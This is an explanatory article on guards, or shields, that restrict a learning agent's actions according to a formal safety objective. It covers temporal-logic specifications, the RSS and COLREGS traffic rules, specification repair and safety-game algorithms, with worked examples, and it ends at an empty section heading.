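# Learning guards on actions from a formal safety objective

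## What a guard on actions is

A guard on actions is a rule that specifies which actions an agent may take in every situation it can be in. Engineers derive the rule from a stated safety objective, such as "never collide", and keep the rule separate from the agent's task. The agent can be a car, a drone, a robot arm or a computer program. In most of the research, the agent learns by trial and error, and the guard is needed because some errors are too serious to make even once.

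Take a car that drives towards a wall. At each moment its control program can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Which of these may it choose? The distance alone does not settle the matter: as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) note in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked and lethal at high speed. Suppose, to have numbers, that braking takes 1 metre per second off the speed, that accelerating adds 1, and that the car then travels for one second at its new speed. It crashes if the distance to the wall reaches zero. For a car now doing 3 metres per second, the answer is this:

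| Distance to the wall | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 m or more | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 to 10 m | yes | yes | no |
| 4 to 6 m | yes | no | no |
| 1 to 3 m | no | no | no |

In the bottom row, the car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. From 3 metres away, it travels 2 metres and then 1 more even under full braking.

### States, policies and rewards

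A *state* is a description of the situation that is detailed enough to predict what can happen next. For the car, it is the distance and the speed. An *action* is one of the choices available to the agent in that state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for assigning to each state either an action or a probability for each action. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going, such as a small loss for each second on the road and a gain on arrival.

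A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent does not know these probabilities and rewards at first. It tries actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected *return*, usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Trying actions whose consequences are still unknown is called *exploration*, and it makes an agent more dangerous while it is learning than afterwards.

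The guard is a function g(s, a) of a state s and an action a. It equals 1 if the agent may take a in s and 0 if it may not. The *permitted set* of s contains all the actions with g(s, a) = 1, so each row of the table above is a permitted set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines exactly this function and allows it to return 0 for a safe action but never 1 for an unsafe one. A guard that often rejects safe actions is *conservative*, and one that seldom does is *permissive*.

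### Why a guard has to look ahead

A guard has to forbid actions that make a later collision unavoidable, as well as those that cause a collision in the next step. Suppose a car is 5 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per second. A guard that checked only the next step would permit every action, including accelerating. But accelerating would leave the car 1 metre from the wall at 4 metres per second, too fast for any later action to prevent a collision. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) therefore distinguishes states that are already failures from states that lead to one. For example, a drone that has hit nothing is still unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

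So the guard needs a stricter rule. It may permit action a in state s only if every state that a can lead to meets two conditions:

1. No collision has happened in it.
2. Its own permitted set contains at least one action.

The rule checks only one step ahead, but this is enough to keep the car safe permanently. Suppose the car starts in a collision-free state with a non-empty permitted set and always takes a permitted action. By the rule, every state that action could lead to is also collision-free and has a non-empty permitted set, so the same reasoning applies to the next state and every state after it. Krasowski and colleagues prove their basic safety proposition by this induction.

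The rule refers to itself, because whether an action is permitted depends on which actions are permitted later. More than one guard can therefore satisfy it, including the guard that forbids every action in every state. The goal is the most permissive guard that satisfies the rule, and there is always exactly one. If two guards both obey the rule, then so does the guard that permits whatever either of them permits, because each action still leads only to states where the guard that allowed it permits some action. Merging all the guards that obey the rule therefore gives the most permissive one. The states in which this guard permits at least one action form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. For the car, these are the states with a distance greater than v(v − 1)/2, which is how far the car travels under full braking from speed v.

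The induction depends on knowing "every state that a can lead to", so someone has to supply a model of the environment that lists those states. If the real road has ice on it and the model does not, the proof does not apply to the real road. The model need not be exact or even probabilistic, but it must include everything that can really happen. It may include more, but including too much can make the guard too restrictive. If the model lets the brakes fail at every step indefinitely, a car is safe only if it stays parked. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves is collision-free in a static environment but would not satisfy some customers.

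### Penalties and cost limits

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for safer reinforcement learning into three kinds: adjusting the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking actions as the agent runs. A guard does the third. The other two are more common and easier to set up, but they leave some safety problems unsolved.

A *penalty* subtracts something from the reward whenever the car crashes. It doesn't prevent crashes during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by crashing. After training the policy may be much safer, but the agent will still risk a crash if it expects to gain more reward than it loses. Say a crash loses 100 points and each second saved earns 1. A driving style that saves two seconds per trip and crashes once in 200 trips loses half a point per trip on average and gains two, so the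 best policy adopts it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 rules out that style, but not one that saves the same time and crashes once in 1,000 trips. A high enough penalty could in principle make every risky style lose more than it gains, but then the result depends on whether the learner has found the best policy. Krasowski and colleagues list some ways learning can go wrong: the reward may omit a detail that the agent exploits, the agent may meet states unlike any it trained on, or it may learn to act safely and ignore the task.

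A *cost limit* treats safety as a separate quantity. The agent maximises its expected return subject to a bound on expected cost, for example at most one collision per thousand trips. Higher speed can then no longer compensate for collisions above the limit. But the bound applies to the average over trips, so a policy can meet it and still fail reliably in fog if fog is rare. A limit of zero would rule this out in theory, but in practice the learner estimates the expected cost from experience, and it has to see collisions to estimate how often they happen. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class both methods as soft constraints, because they can be unsafe in training, especially early on, and usually converge to a safer policy but without a formal guarantee.

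A correct guard ensures safety from the first step of training and under any policy, including a random one. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages in a simulated grid world while a second drone could behave in any way, including trying to ram it. Learners with and without a guard both received a negative reward for collisions. The unguarded learner eventually learned to avoid them and reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The guarded learner never collided and converged in a fraction of the time. This is a favourable case, since avoiding the second drone was the hard part of the task and the guard handled it. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a guard can slow learning by restricting exploration.

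The guard has to stay on after training, because an agent that has learned under one may never have needed to find out which actions are dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) considered punishing the agent each time it proposed a forbidden action, but pointed out that this does not guarantee that the final policy will never propose one.

In exchange, the guard requires a model, which the soft methods do not need. Krasowski and colleagues therefore regard soft constraints as promising where unsafe actions do no major damage. A guard also cannot guarantee that the task gets done, or prevent harms that the safety objective omits. How much it reduces performance depends on how permissive it is. Hsu and colleagues show that under the most permissive guard, an agent that ignores safety can still reach the best performance available to any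 safe policy. A conservative guard gives no such assurance, and the most permissive one is too hard to compute for most robots of practical interest.

### Where the idea came from

Guards predate the idea of putting them on learning agents. In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham studied systems that move from event to event, such as factory lines and communication protocols. A *supervisor* observes the events and can disable some of them. It cannot disable others, such as a machine breaking down, so it has to keep the system out of situations where such an event would do harm. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. A set is controllable if no event that the supervisor cannot disable leads out of it. Merging two controllable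 sets gives another, so a largest one exists, for the same reason that a most permissive guard does.

Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The rooms are connected by one-way doors, each usable by only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one. The animals must never share a room, must always be able to return to their starting rooms, and should otherwise have as much freedom as possible. If the cat leaves its room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only those rooms from which it can get back.

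Game theory has a similar concept, the *permissive strategy*, which Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz studied in 2002. It can allow several moves at each position, whereas an ordinary strategy gives only one. For safety objectives, a most permissive winning strategy always exists. For objectives of the form "eventually reach the charger", it generally does not, because a robot may take ten steps or a thousand and still get there, and any deadline in the rule forbids some behaviour that would have succeeded.

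Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, combined this work with reinforcement learning. Their method computes a permissive strategy from the specification, deletes every transition the strategy does not allow, and runs a standard learning algorithm on what remains. They proved that, for a class of safety specifications, the learned policy has the best worst-case performance of all policies that satisfy the specification.

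The method was tested with two robots taking turns on a grid. The controlled robot had to avoid the other and earned 1 point for each move that left them diagonally adjacent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum discounted total is 10 × 0.9ᵏ from a state in which k moves pass before the first point. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which match the maximum for k from 0 to 3. On a 10-by-10 grid, a laptop took 300 seconds to compute the guard and 772 seconds to learn the policy.

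In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues measured how permissiveness affects reward. On a 3-by-3 grid, the robot also had to keep returning to one of two corners forever, an objective with no most permissive strategy. They replaced it with stricter versions that set a deadline for each return. The best discounted reward was 8.09 with the tightest deadline and 9.86 with the loosest, while learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276. A permissive strategy computed directly from the original objective allowed only 5.74. All of these guards were sound, so the differences in reward come entirely from the safe behaviour they ruled out.

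The word "shield" comes from hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed protecting circuit designs that are too complex to verify by attaching a small component that corrects the design's output only when it would violate a critical property. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller, which can be arbitrarily complex as long as the two roads never have a green light at the same time. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. They objected that the method of Wen and colleagues does not work with function approximation, which replaces a table of values with a neural network or similar device, and so could not handle complex tasks. Their shield needs only the safety specification and a coarse model of the environment, and it treats the learner largely as a black box.

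### One object, several names

Since these communities worked partly in isolation, the guard has collected names. Hsu and colleagues complain of "occasional reinvention of existing ideas" for just this reason. The main terms differ at the edges:

| Name | Where it is common | How it differs from a bare guard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Control of event-driven systems | Can disable only some events; may depend on the whole history |
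| Multi-strategy | Verification of probabilistic systems | May serve objectives other than safety; may draw the permitted set at random |
| Shield | Formal methods | Includes the component that enforces the guard |
| Action mask | Deep reinforcement learning | A list of available actions; often excludes only meaningless moves |
| Safety filter | Control theory and robotics | Takes a proposed action and returns a safe one |
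| Control envelope | Proofs about continuous motion | Describes the permitted actions by formulas |

The line between guards and related concepts is not sharp. *Safety with Agency* (2025), on assisted race driving, defines a safety filter as "a supervisory control scheme". *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) describes multi-strategies, which give each state a non-empty set of allowed actions. These are guards under another name, but the paper's running example limits the expected number of moves a robot needs to reach its goal, which has nothing to do with danger.

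For someone building a system, the most important distinction is between the rule and its enforcement. The function g(s, a) determines whether an action is permitted, but not what happens after a refusal. A shield or safety filter also has to handle forbidden actions, either by offering the agent only permitted ones (masking), by substituting some permitted action (replacement), or by substituting the nearest permitted one (projection). Two systems with the same guard can therefore behave quite differently.

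## Writing the safety objective as a formal specification

A driver understands "do not collide" without explanation, but a program that computes a guard needs a condition that is either true or false of any course of events. The simplest kind is an *invariant*, which must hold in every state, for example "the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least half a metre". Writing this invariant settles questions that "do not collide" leaves open, such as whether a traffic cone and a child need the same margin.

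A program can check an invariant by looking at one state at a time, but some safety rules also depend on earlier states. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order under two rules. The robot must never crash into a wall, which is an invariant, and it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Checking the second rule requires knowing how long the robot has already been on the bomb, which its position alone does not determine.

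### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express both rules. An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, the endless sequence of states and actions that one run produces. Its building blocks are propositions such as "crash" or "bomb", which hold or fail at each step. The usual symbols connect them (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then"), and four operators refer to time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
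|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬crash |
| X p | p holds at the next step | red → X stopped |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | F goal |
| p U q | q holds at some point, and p holds until then | wait U green |

The first rule for the robot is G ¬crash. The second is G ¬(bomb ∧ X bomb ∧ X X bomb), which means the robot must never be on a bomb for three steps in a row.

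Both are *safety specifications*, which means that every trace that breaks one has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right, such as everything up to the crash. F goal is a *liveness* specification, which requires something good to happen eventually. No finite run breaks it, because the robot may still reach the goal however long it has wandered. Adding a deadline turns a liveness specification into a safety specification, as in Könighofer and colleagues' example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. Safety rules therefore rely mostly on G and X, and use F only with a time limit. U needs a limit too, because it requires q to happen eventually.

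### From a formula to an automaton

Standard algorithms translate any LTL safety formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a few internal states that reads the trace one step at a time. For the bomb rule it only has to count:

| Consecutive steps on a bomb so far | If the next step is on a bomb | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | violation | 0 |
| violation | violation | violation |

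Adding the no-crash rule means that a crash leads from any row to "violation". On its own, this rule needs only one state besides "violation", because there is nothing to count.

The guard then works with pairs of a grid cell and a count. A 9-by-9 grid has at most 81 × 3 = 243 such pairs, not counting violations. An action that keeps the robot on a bomb can be acceptable at a count of 1 but never at 2. In this larger state space, the specification is again an invariant, namely that "violation" is never reached. The algorithms that compute guards therefore need to handle only one kind of objective, however complex the original formula was.

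The learner must also receive the count. Otherwise, the same action would sometimes be available in a cell and sometimes not, for no reason the learner could observe. Alshiekh and colleagues assume the learner has this information when they argue that learning still converges.

### Choices behind the formula

**Variables.** A guard is easier to compute when the specification and the environment model contain fewer variables. Könighofer and colleagues drop the temperature and the destination from their drone example. Alshiekh and colleagues had a neural network steer a simulated car using its position and heading, while the guard received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. But a variable can be dropped only if it affects neither the safety condition nor how the remaining variables change. Temperature may not matter to a drone, but it changes the braking distance on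 a road that can freeze.

The variables that remain must also be measurable. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the learner of Alshiekh and colleagues received only the screen image, while the guard read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. On a real submarine, the guard would have to get such values from sensors. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

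**Time horizon.** "Never" can mean for all time or for a fixed number of steps. A shorter horizon takes less computation to check, but the check can miss a crash that happens just after it ends. For example, a car 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second would pass a check that stopped at that moment. Krasowski and colleagues accept a finite horizon if the system ends up in a set of states already known to be safe, or if the episode is over by then.

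**Absolute or probabilistic safety.** An absolute objective treats a one-in-a-million event the same as a likely one. This suits cases where nobody has enough data to estimate probabilities, but it can be very restrictive. A probabilistic objective instead limits the probability of harm, and usually needs a finite horizon. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 at every step, the chance of avoiding harm for 100,000 steps is below 1 in 20,000, and over an unlimited time it is zero. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon.

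**Other agents.** The specification needs assumptions about how other road users behave, such as that they can do anything, that they stay below some top speed, or that they obey the traffic rules. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but they leave the agent fewer permitted actions, and sometimes none.

### When no action rules out a collision

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. Their example is a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway, which could be hit whatever it does. The car could only be sure of avoiding that position by staying parked, and a parked car can also be hit. If the other drivers may do anything, the winning region is therefore empty and the guard forbids every action in every state.

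Krasowski and colleagues note that specifications are therefore often weakened in practice to *passive safety* or *legal safety*, which do not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations.

Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest if anything hits it. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write this as the invariant that if the robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. They assume only that obstacles have a top speed. For example, a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs one second and 1 metre to stop. A forklift at 5 metres per second covers 5 metres in that second, so the robot must start braking while the two are still more than 6 metres apart, plus an allowance for its reaction time. There are no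 collisions if everything that moves follows this rule. Otherwise something may still hit the robot, but the robot adds no speed of its own to the impact.

The weakness is that the robot may stop anywhere, including right in front of a forklift that can no longer brake in time. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also consider *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. An obstacle with top speed V, reaction time τ and braking power b needs a distance of V²/(2b) + τV. For a forklift with a top speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of one second and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. This specification requires more information about the forklift, and the proof is harder because it must show that the forklift has some way to avoid the collision. The robot meets the specification even if the driver fails to use it.

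### Legal safety on the road

Legal safety requires that the agent never be at fault. The difficulty is that law, like the written policies that companies give to software agents, consists of prose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started from the "duty of care" in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Their *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

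1. A driver must not run into the car ahead.
2. A driver who moves into another lane must leave the cars there enough room.
3. A driver with the right of way must not insist on it when others fail to yield.
4. Drivers must take extra care where something could be hidden from view.
5. A driver who can prevent an accident has to do so, unless that would cause a different one.

For the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The safe distance is

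d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the most the rear car accelerates during it. The rear car then brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of one second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

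This defines a guard that sets no limit while the distance is safe. Once the distance is unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again. If several cars impose limits, it obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits another from behind, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. They also prove that there are no collisions on a multi-lane road if all cars follow the full set of responses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduced the no-collision proof for motion along the road in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

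The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than B, but the rear car cannot know how hard that car is able to brake. A higher B is more likely to cover the car's true ability, but it also increases the safe distance. If B were infinite, the formula would treat every car in front as stationary, and the safe distance in the example would grow to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since the values determine what a driver may assume about others. Setting them is a political decision about how much traffic to give up for how much safety. A proof cannot make that decision or show that a court would assign fault as the formulas do. Anyone judging a car with such a guard should look at all its collisions, including those that the formulas do not blame on it.

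### Legal safety at sea

Ships already have detailed rules for avoiding each other, the COLREGS of 1972. When two power-driven vessels are on a collision course, the rules may require one to give way and the other to hold its course and speed. The give-way rules all have the same form, which Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, write in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities and real time. Slightly simplified, the rule for crossing vessels is

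G (persistent crossing → F[t, t+m] manoeuvre ∧ F[t, t+2m] ¬collision course).

A crossing is persistent if it lasts at least time t. The vessel then has a further time m to make the required turn and time 2m to get off the collision course. Because both uses of F have deadlines, this is still a safety specification.

Signal temporal logic also gives each trace a *robustness*, a number that measures by how much the trace satisfies or breaks the formula. For "always stay at least 100 metres away", a closest approach of 130 metres scores 30 and one of 80 metres scores −20. An "if … then" formula about giving way needs more care, because a vessel that never meets another also satisfies it. Müller and colleagues therefore score the "if" and "then" parts separately, to distinguish vessels that give way correctly from those that never had to.

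In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) used such rules to restrict a learning agent to compliant actions. They had to rank the rules, since holding course is wrong if the other vessel fails to give way. An emergency rule for last-minute manoeuvres comes first, then the give-way rules, then the duty to hold course. In simulated encounters, the restricted agent never broke the formalised rules or collided. Agents that learned about the rules only through the reward still broke them and collided after training.

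All of this covers encounters between two vessels. With three, a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn away for another, and the COLREGS do not settle which duty prevails. Krasowski and Althoff left such cases out. A captain can improvise in them, but a guard built from the rules would permit no action.

### Safety without progress

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every safety objective described so far. Adding F goal to the specification would rule this out, but a guard cannot enforce F goal by forbidding actions one at a time, because no single step of waiting violates it. The guard can only keep the goal within reach, for instance by stopping a drone from draining its battery too far from its destination. The reward, or some other part of the system, has to make the agent go to the goal.

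Even guaranteeing that a robot can still reach its goal requires assumptions that safety alone does not. An obstacle might move in front of the robot each time the robot finds a new route. This harms nobody, but the robot never arrives. Mitsch and colleagues therefore had to specify how much obstruction is acceptable before they could prove that their robots reach a waypoint or get through an intersection. For example, an obstacle may block the way only for a limited time.

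### Repairing a specification

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that rewrites its own specification when an assumption turns out to be false while the agent is running. The specification uses GR(1), a part of LTL whose formulas have the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include goals that must be met again and again. Computing a strategy takes polynomial time for GR(1), but for unrestricted LTL the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

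One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must run after the water gets high, and it must stay off after methane appears, because pumping could set off an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees. The repair goes as follows:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
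2. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether any strategy can still meet all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new guard.
4. If not, it works out how the environment could defeat the system, and the first program uses this to weaken the guarantees.

In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water always to be cleared eventually. The check showed this was impossible because methane could stay forever, so they assumed that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row.

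They trained learners in a mine where the original assumption held and tested them in one where it did not. Success here means meeting the repaired guarantees:

| System | Success rate in the test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a guard | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed guard for both guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with the self-repairing guard | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |

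The self-repairing guard gave up little reward compared with the fixed guard, and far less than the controller that did not learn. In Seaquest, Georgescu and colleagues made the oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped only the diver rescues that had become impossible. The learner was safe in every test, with an average reward of 59. Two learners trained with cost limits were also safe but earned 20 and 22. With a guard computed in advance from the correct oxygen model, the reward was 76.

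A perfect score is easier to get against repaired guarantees than against the originals, because a repair can only leave the guarantees as they are or weaken them. It also matters which guarantee the repair weakens, since letting the pump run in methane would have been an equally good logical solution to the conflict in the mine. An engineer can read and check the changes, though perhaps only after the agent has acted on them. Repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues name it as a possible bottleneck for large specifications. The delay is acceptable in a simulated mine, but a moving car would need a fallback controller, a simple program known to keep it safe, such as one that brakes to a standstill.

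## Computing a guard from a finite model

If the environment model has finitely many states and actions, a program can compute the most permissive guard exactly. The method treats safety as a game in which the agent tries to avoid a violation forever and the environment tries to cause one. The guard therefore has to work even under the worst sequence of events that the model allows, though the method doesn't assume that the wind or another driver is hostile.

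### The backward algorithm

Each position in this *safety game* combines a state of the environment model with a state of the specification's automaton, for example a robot's cell with its count of consecutive steps on a bomb. In every round, the agent picks an action and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the model lists for it. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches "violation". The algorithm works backwards from there:

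1. Mark every position in which a violation has already happened.
2. Find the unmarked positions in which every action has at least one marked outcome, and mark them too. Whatever the agent does there, the environment can move the game to a marked position.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds nothing new.
4. The unmarked positions form the winning region. In each of them, permit exactly the actions whose outcomes all lie in the winning region.

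Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which a southwest wind can push a drone off course. From one cell next to a building, the drone can fly north or east, and either way the wind can carry it northeast into the building. The algorithm marks this cell in its first round, although the drone has not yet crashed there. In later rounds, it marks cells from which the wind takes two or three steps to cause the crash.

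### The car and the wall by hand

The example of the car driving towards a wall is a game small enough to solve on paper. As before, the car's speed v changes by at most 1 at each step, and the car then moves at the new speed. Let d be the number of free one-metre cells in front of the car. The car is then d + 1 metres from the wall, and it crashes if d falls below 0. Suppose its top speed is 4.

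Braking from speed v moves the car v − 1 cells, so the first round marks all states with d < v − 1. From these, even braking causes an immediate crash. The next rounds add states from which braking leads to a marked state:

| Speed v | Round 1 marks | Round 2 marks | Round 3 marks | Winning region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | nothing | nothing | nothing | d ≥ 0 |
| 2 | d = 0 | nothing | nothing | d ≥ 1 |
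| 3 | d = 0, 1 | d = 2 | nothing | d ≥ 3 |
| 4 | d = 0, 1, 2 | d = 3, 4 | d = 5 | d ≥ 6 |

From the state d = 5, v = 4, braking moves the car 3 cells, to d = 2, v = 3. Braking again moves it 2 cells, to d = 0, v = 2. Braking a third time moves it one more cell, into the wall. The other actions only make the crash happen sooner. Because the crash takes three steps under braking, the algorithm finds this state in round 3. It finds no new states in round 4, so it stops.

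The last column matches the braking formula given earlier, which in free cells reads d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. The permitted actions follow from it. At speed 2:

- Braking leads to speed 1 and d − 1 free cells. Speed 1 requires at least 0, so the guard permits braking if d ≥ 1.
- Keeping speed leads to speed 2 and d − 2 free cells. Speed 2 requires at least 1, so d must be at least 3.
- Accelerating leads to speed 3 and d − 3 free cells. Speed 3 requires at least 3, so d must be at least 6.

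So far each action has had only one outcome. Suppose the road may be icy, so a moving car can slide one cell further than its speed. Each action that leaves the car moving then has two possible outcomes, and both must lie in the winning region. At speed 2, braking now requires d ≥ 2, keeping speed requires d ≥ 5, and accelerating requires d ≥ 9.

### Running time and permissiveness

Keeping a count of the usable actions at each position is faster than rescanning every position in every round. Whenever the program marks a position, it strikes off all the actions that could lead there. When a position has no usable actions left, the program marks it as well. The program processes each transition only once, so the running time is linear in the size of the game graph. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis on shields, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), gives the bound as O(|S| · |A|) for |S| states and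 |A| actions.

The resulting guard is safe because every position in the winning region has at least one permitted action (otherwise the algorithm would have marked it), and no permitted action leads out of the region. It is also the most permissive safe guard for the model. Any action that it forbids in the winning region has a marked outcome. If the algorithm marked that outcome in round k, the environment can force a violation within k further steps, whatever the agent does, so a guard that permitted the action would not be safe. The guard needs no memory beyond the current position.

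Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that does not know the true probabilities. For every action the guard forbids, they construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and gives every outcome in the model a positive probability. In that environment, the action leads to a violation with positive probability, however the agent behaves afterwards. If some of the model's outcomes never occur in the true environment, some forbidden actions may be safe. No algorithm can identify these actions from the same model, so an engineer who wants a more permissive guard has to supply a more precise model.

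If the environment does something that the model rules out, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the agent. Without this convention, the agent could lose through events that are impossible under the model. But a guard built this way permits every action after such an event, so its builder should detect these events separately and hand over to a fallback controller.

### A water tank

For a case with real environment choices and some memory, Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times, depending on demand. The specification has two parts:

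- The level must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres.
- After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

Because of the valve rule, a position must include how long ago the valve last switched. Six valve conditions are enough: open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds. Combining the specification with the model of the water level gives a game with 602 states (roughly a hundred levels times six conditions), most of which are winning.

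The guard forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nobody draws any water, so the level rises by 6 litres. From 93 litres it reaches 99, which is still allowed, but from 94 it reaches 100, which is not. The lower limit follows in the same way. A closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out, so the guard permits closing it only at 4 litres or more.

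Neither 93 nor 4 appears in the specification. The algorithm computed them in less than a second. An engineer could have worked them out by hand for this tank, but could also easily have considered only the next second and written "do not open above 98".

### The size of the model

A linear-time computation can still take too long if the graph is enormous, and every additional variable multiplies the graph's size. Cano Córdoba computed a guard for a car that approaches an uncontrolled intersection in the driving simulator Carla while another car approaches from the side. The model contains each car's distance from the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and each car's speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1, which gives 51 × 51 × 21 × 21, or about 1.15 million, combinations. Both cars can accelerate, brake or coast, and the guard has to prevent a collision whatever the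 other car does. Computing this guard took 1.5 seconds.

A third car would multiply the number of combinations by 51 × 21 = 1,071, to more than a billion, and a fourth would bring it above a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more.

The easiest way to make the model smaller is, as already mentioned, to drop variables that do not affect safety. Including ten possible destinations would make the intersection game ten times larger without changing any permitted set. Coarser steps also help, but rounding can make the model wrong. To compensate, Cano Córdoba overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. The guard prevented collisions in all the tests, but rounding errors occasionally took the car into states where no action was permitted.

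### One guard per pedestrian

Another remedy is to split the problem. In a second set of experiments, Cano Córdoba simulated a car that had to cross a parking lot among several pedestrians. If each pedestrian can be in any of 1,000 places, three pedestrians can be arranged in a billion ways. The system therefore used a separate guard for each pedestrian near the car, computed from a model of only the car and that pedestrian. It allowed only the actions that every guard permitted. These guards tolerated a small risk of collision, but guards for absolute safety can be combined in the same way.

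The gain in size means giving up the safety proof. Each guard keeps its own permitted set from becoming empty, but none checks that the sets overlap. For example, the car might be able to avoid one pedestrian only by accelerating and another only by braking. Cano Córdoba acknowledges this possibility but did not encounter it, because full braking is usually safe at parking speeds. That argument would be much weaker on a faster road with a lorry close behind.

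The experiments compared the guards with automatic emergency braking in 20 random arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds:

| Average | Emergency braking only | Both | Guards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

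The guards intervened earlier and more gently, and the distance to pedestrians hardly changed. This is modest evidence for a smoother ride, because the comparison used 20 arrangements and the standard deviations were often larger than the differences. The results provide little evidence about which system prevents more accidents, since the thesis reports no collision counts for the comparison.

### Several learning agents

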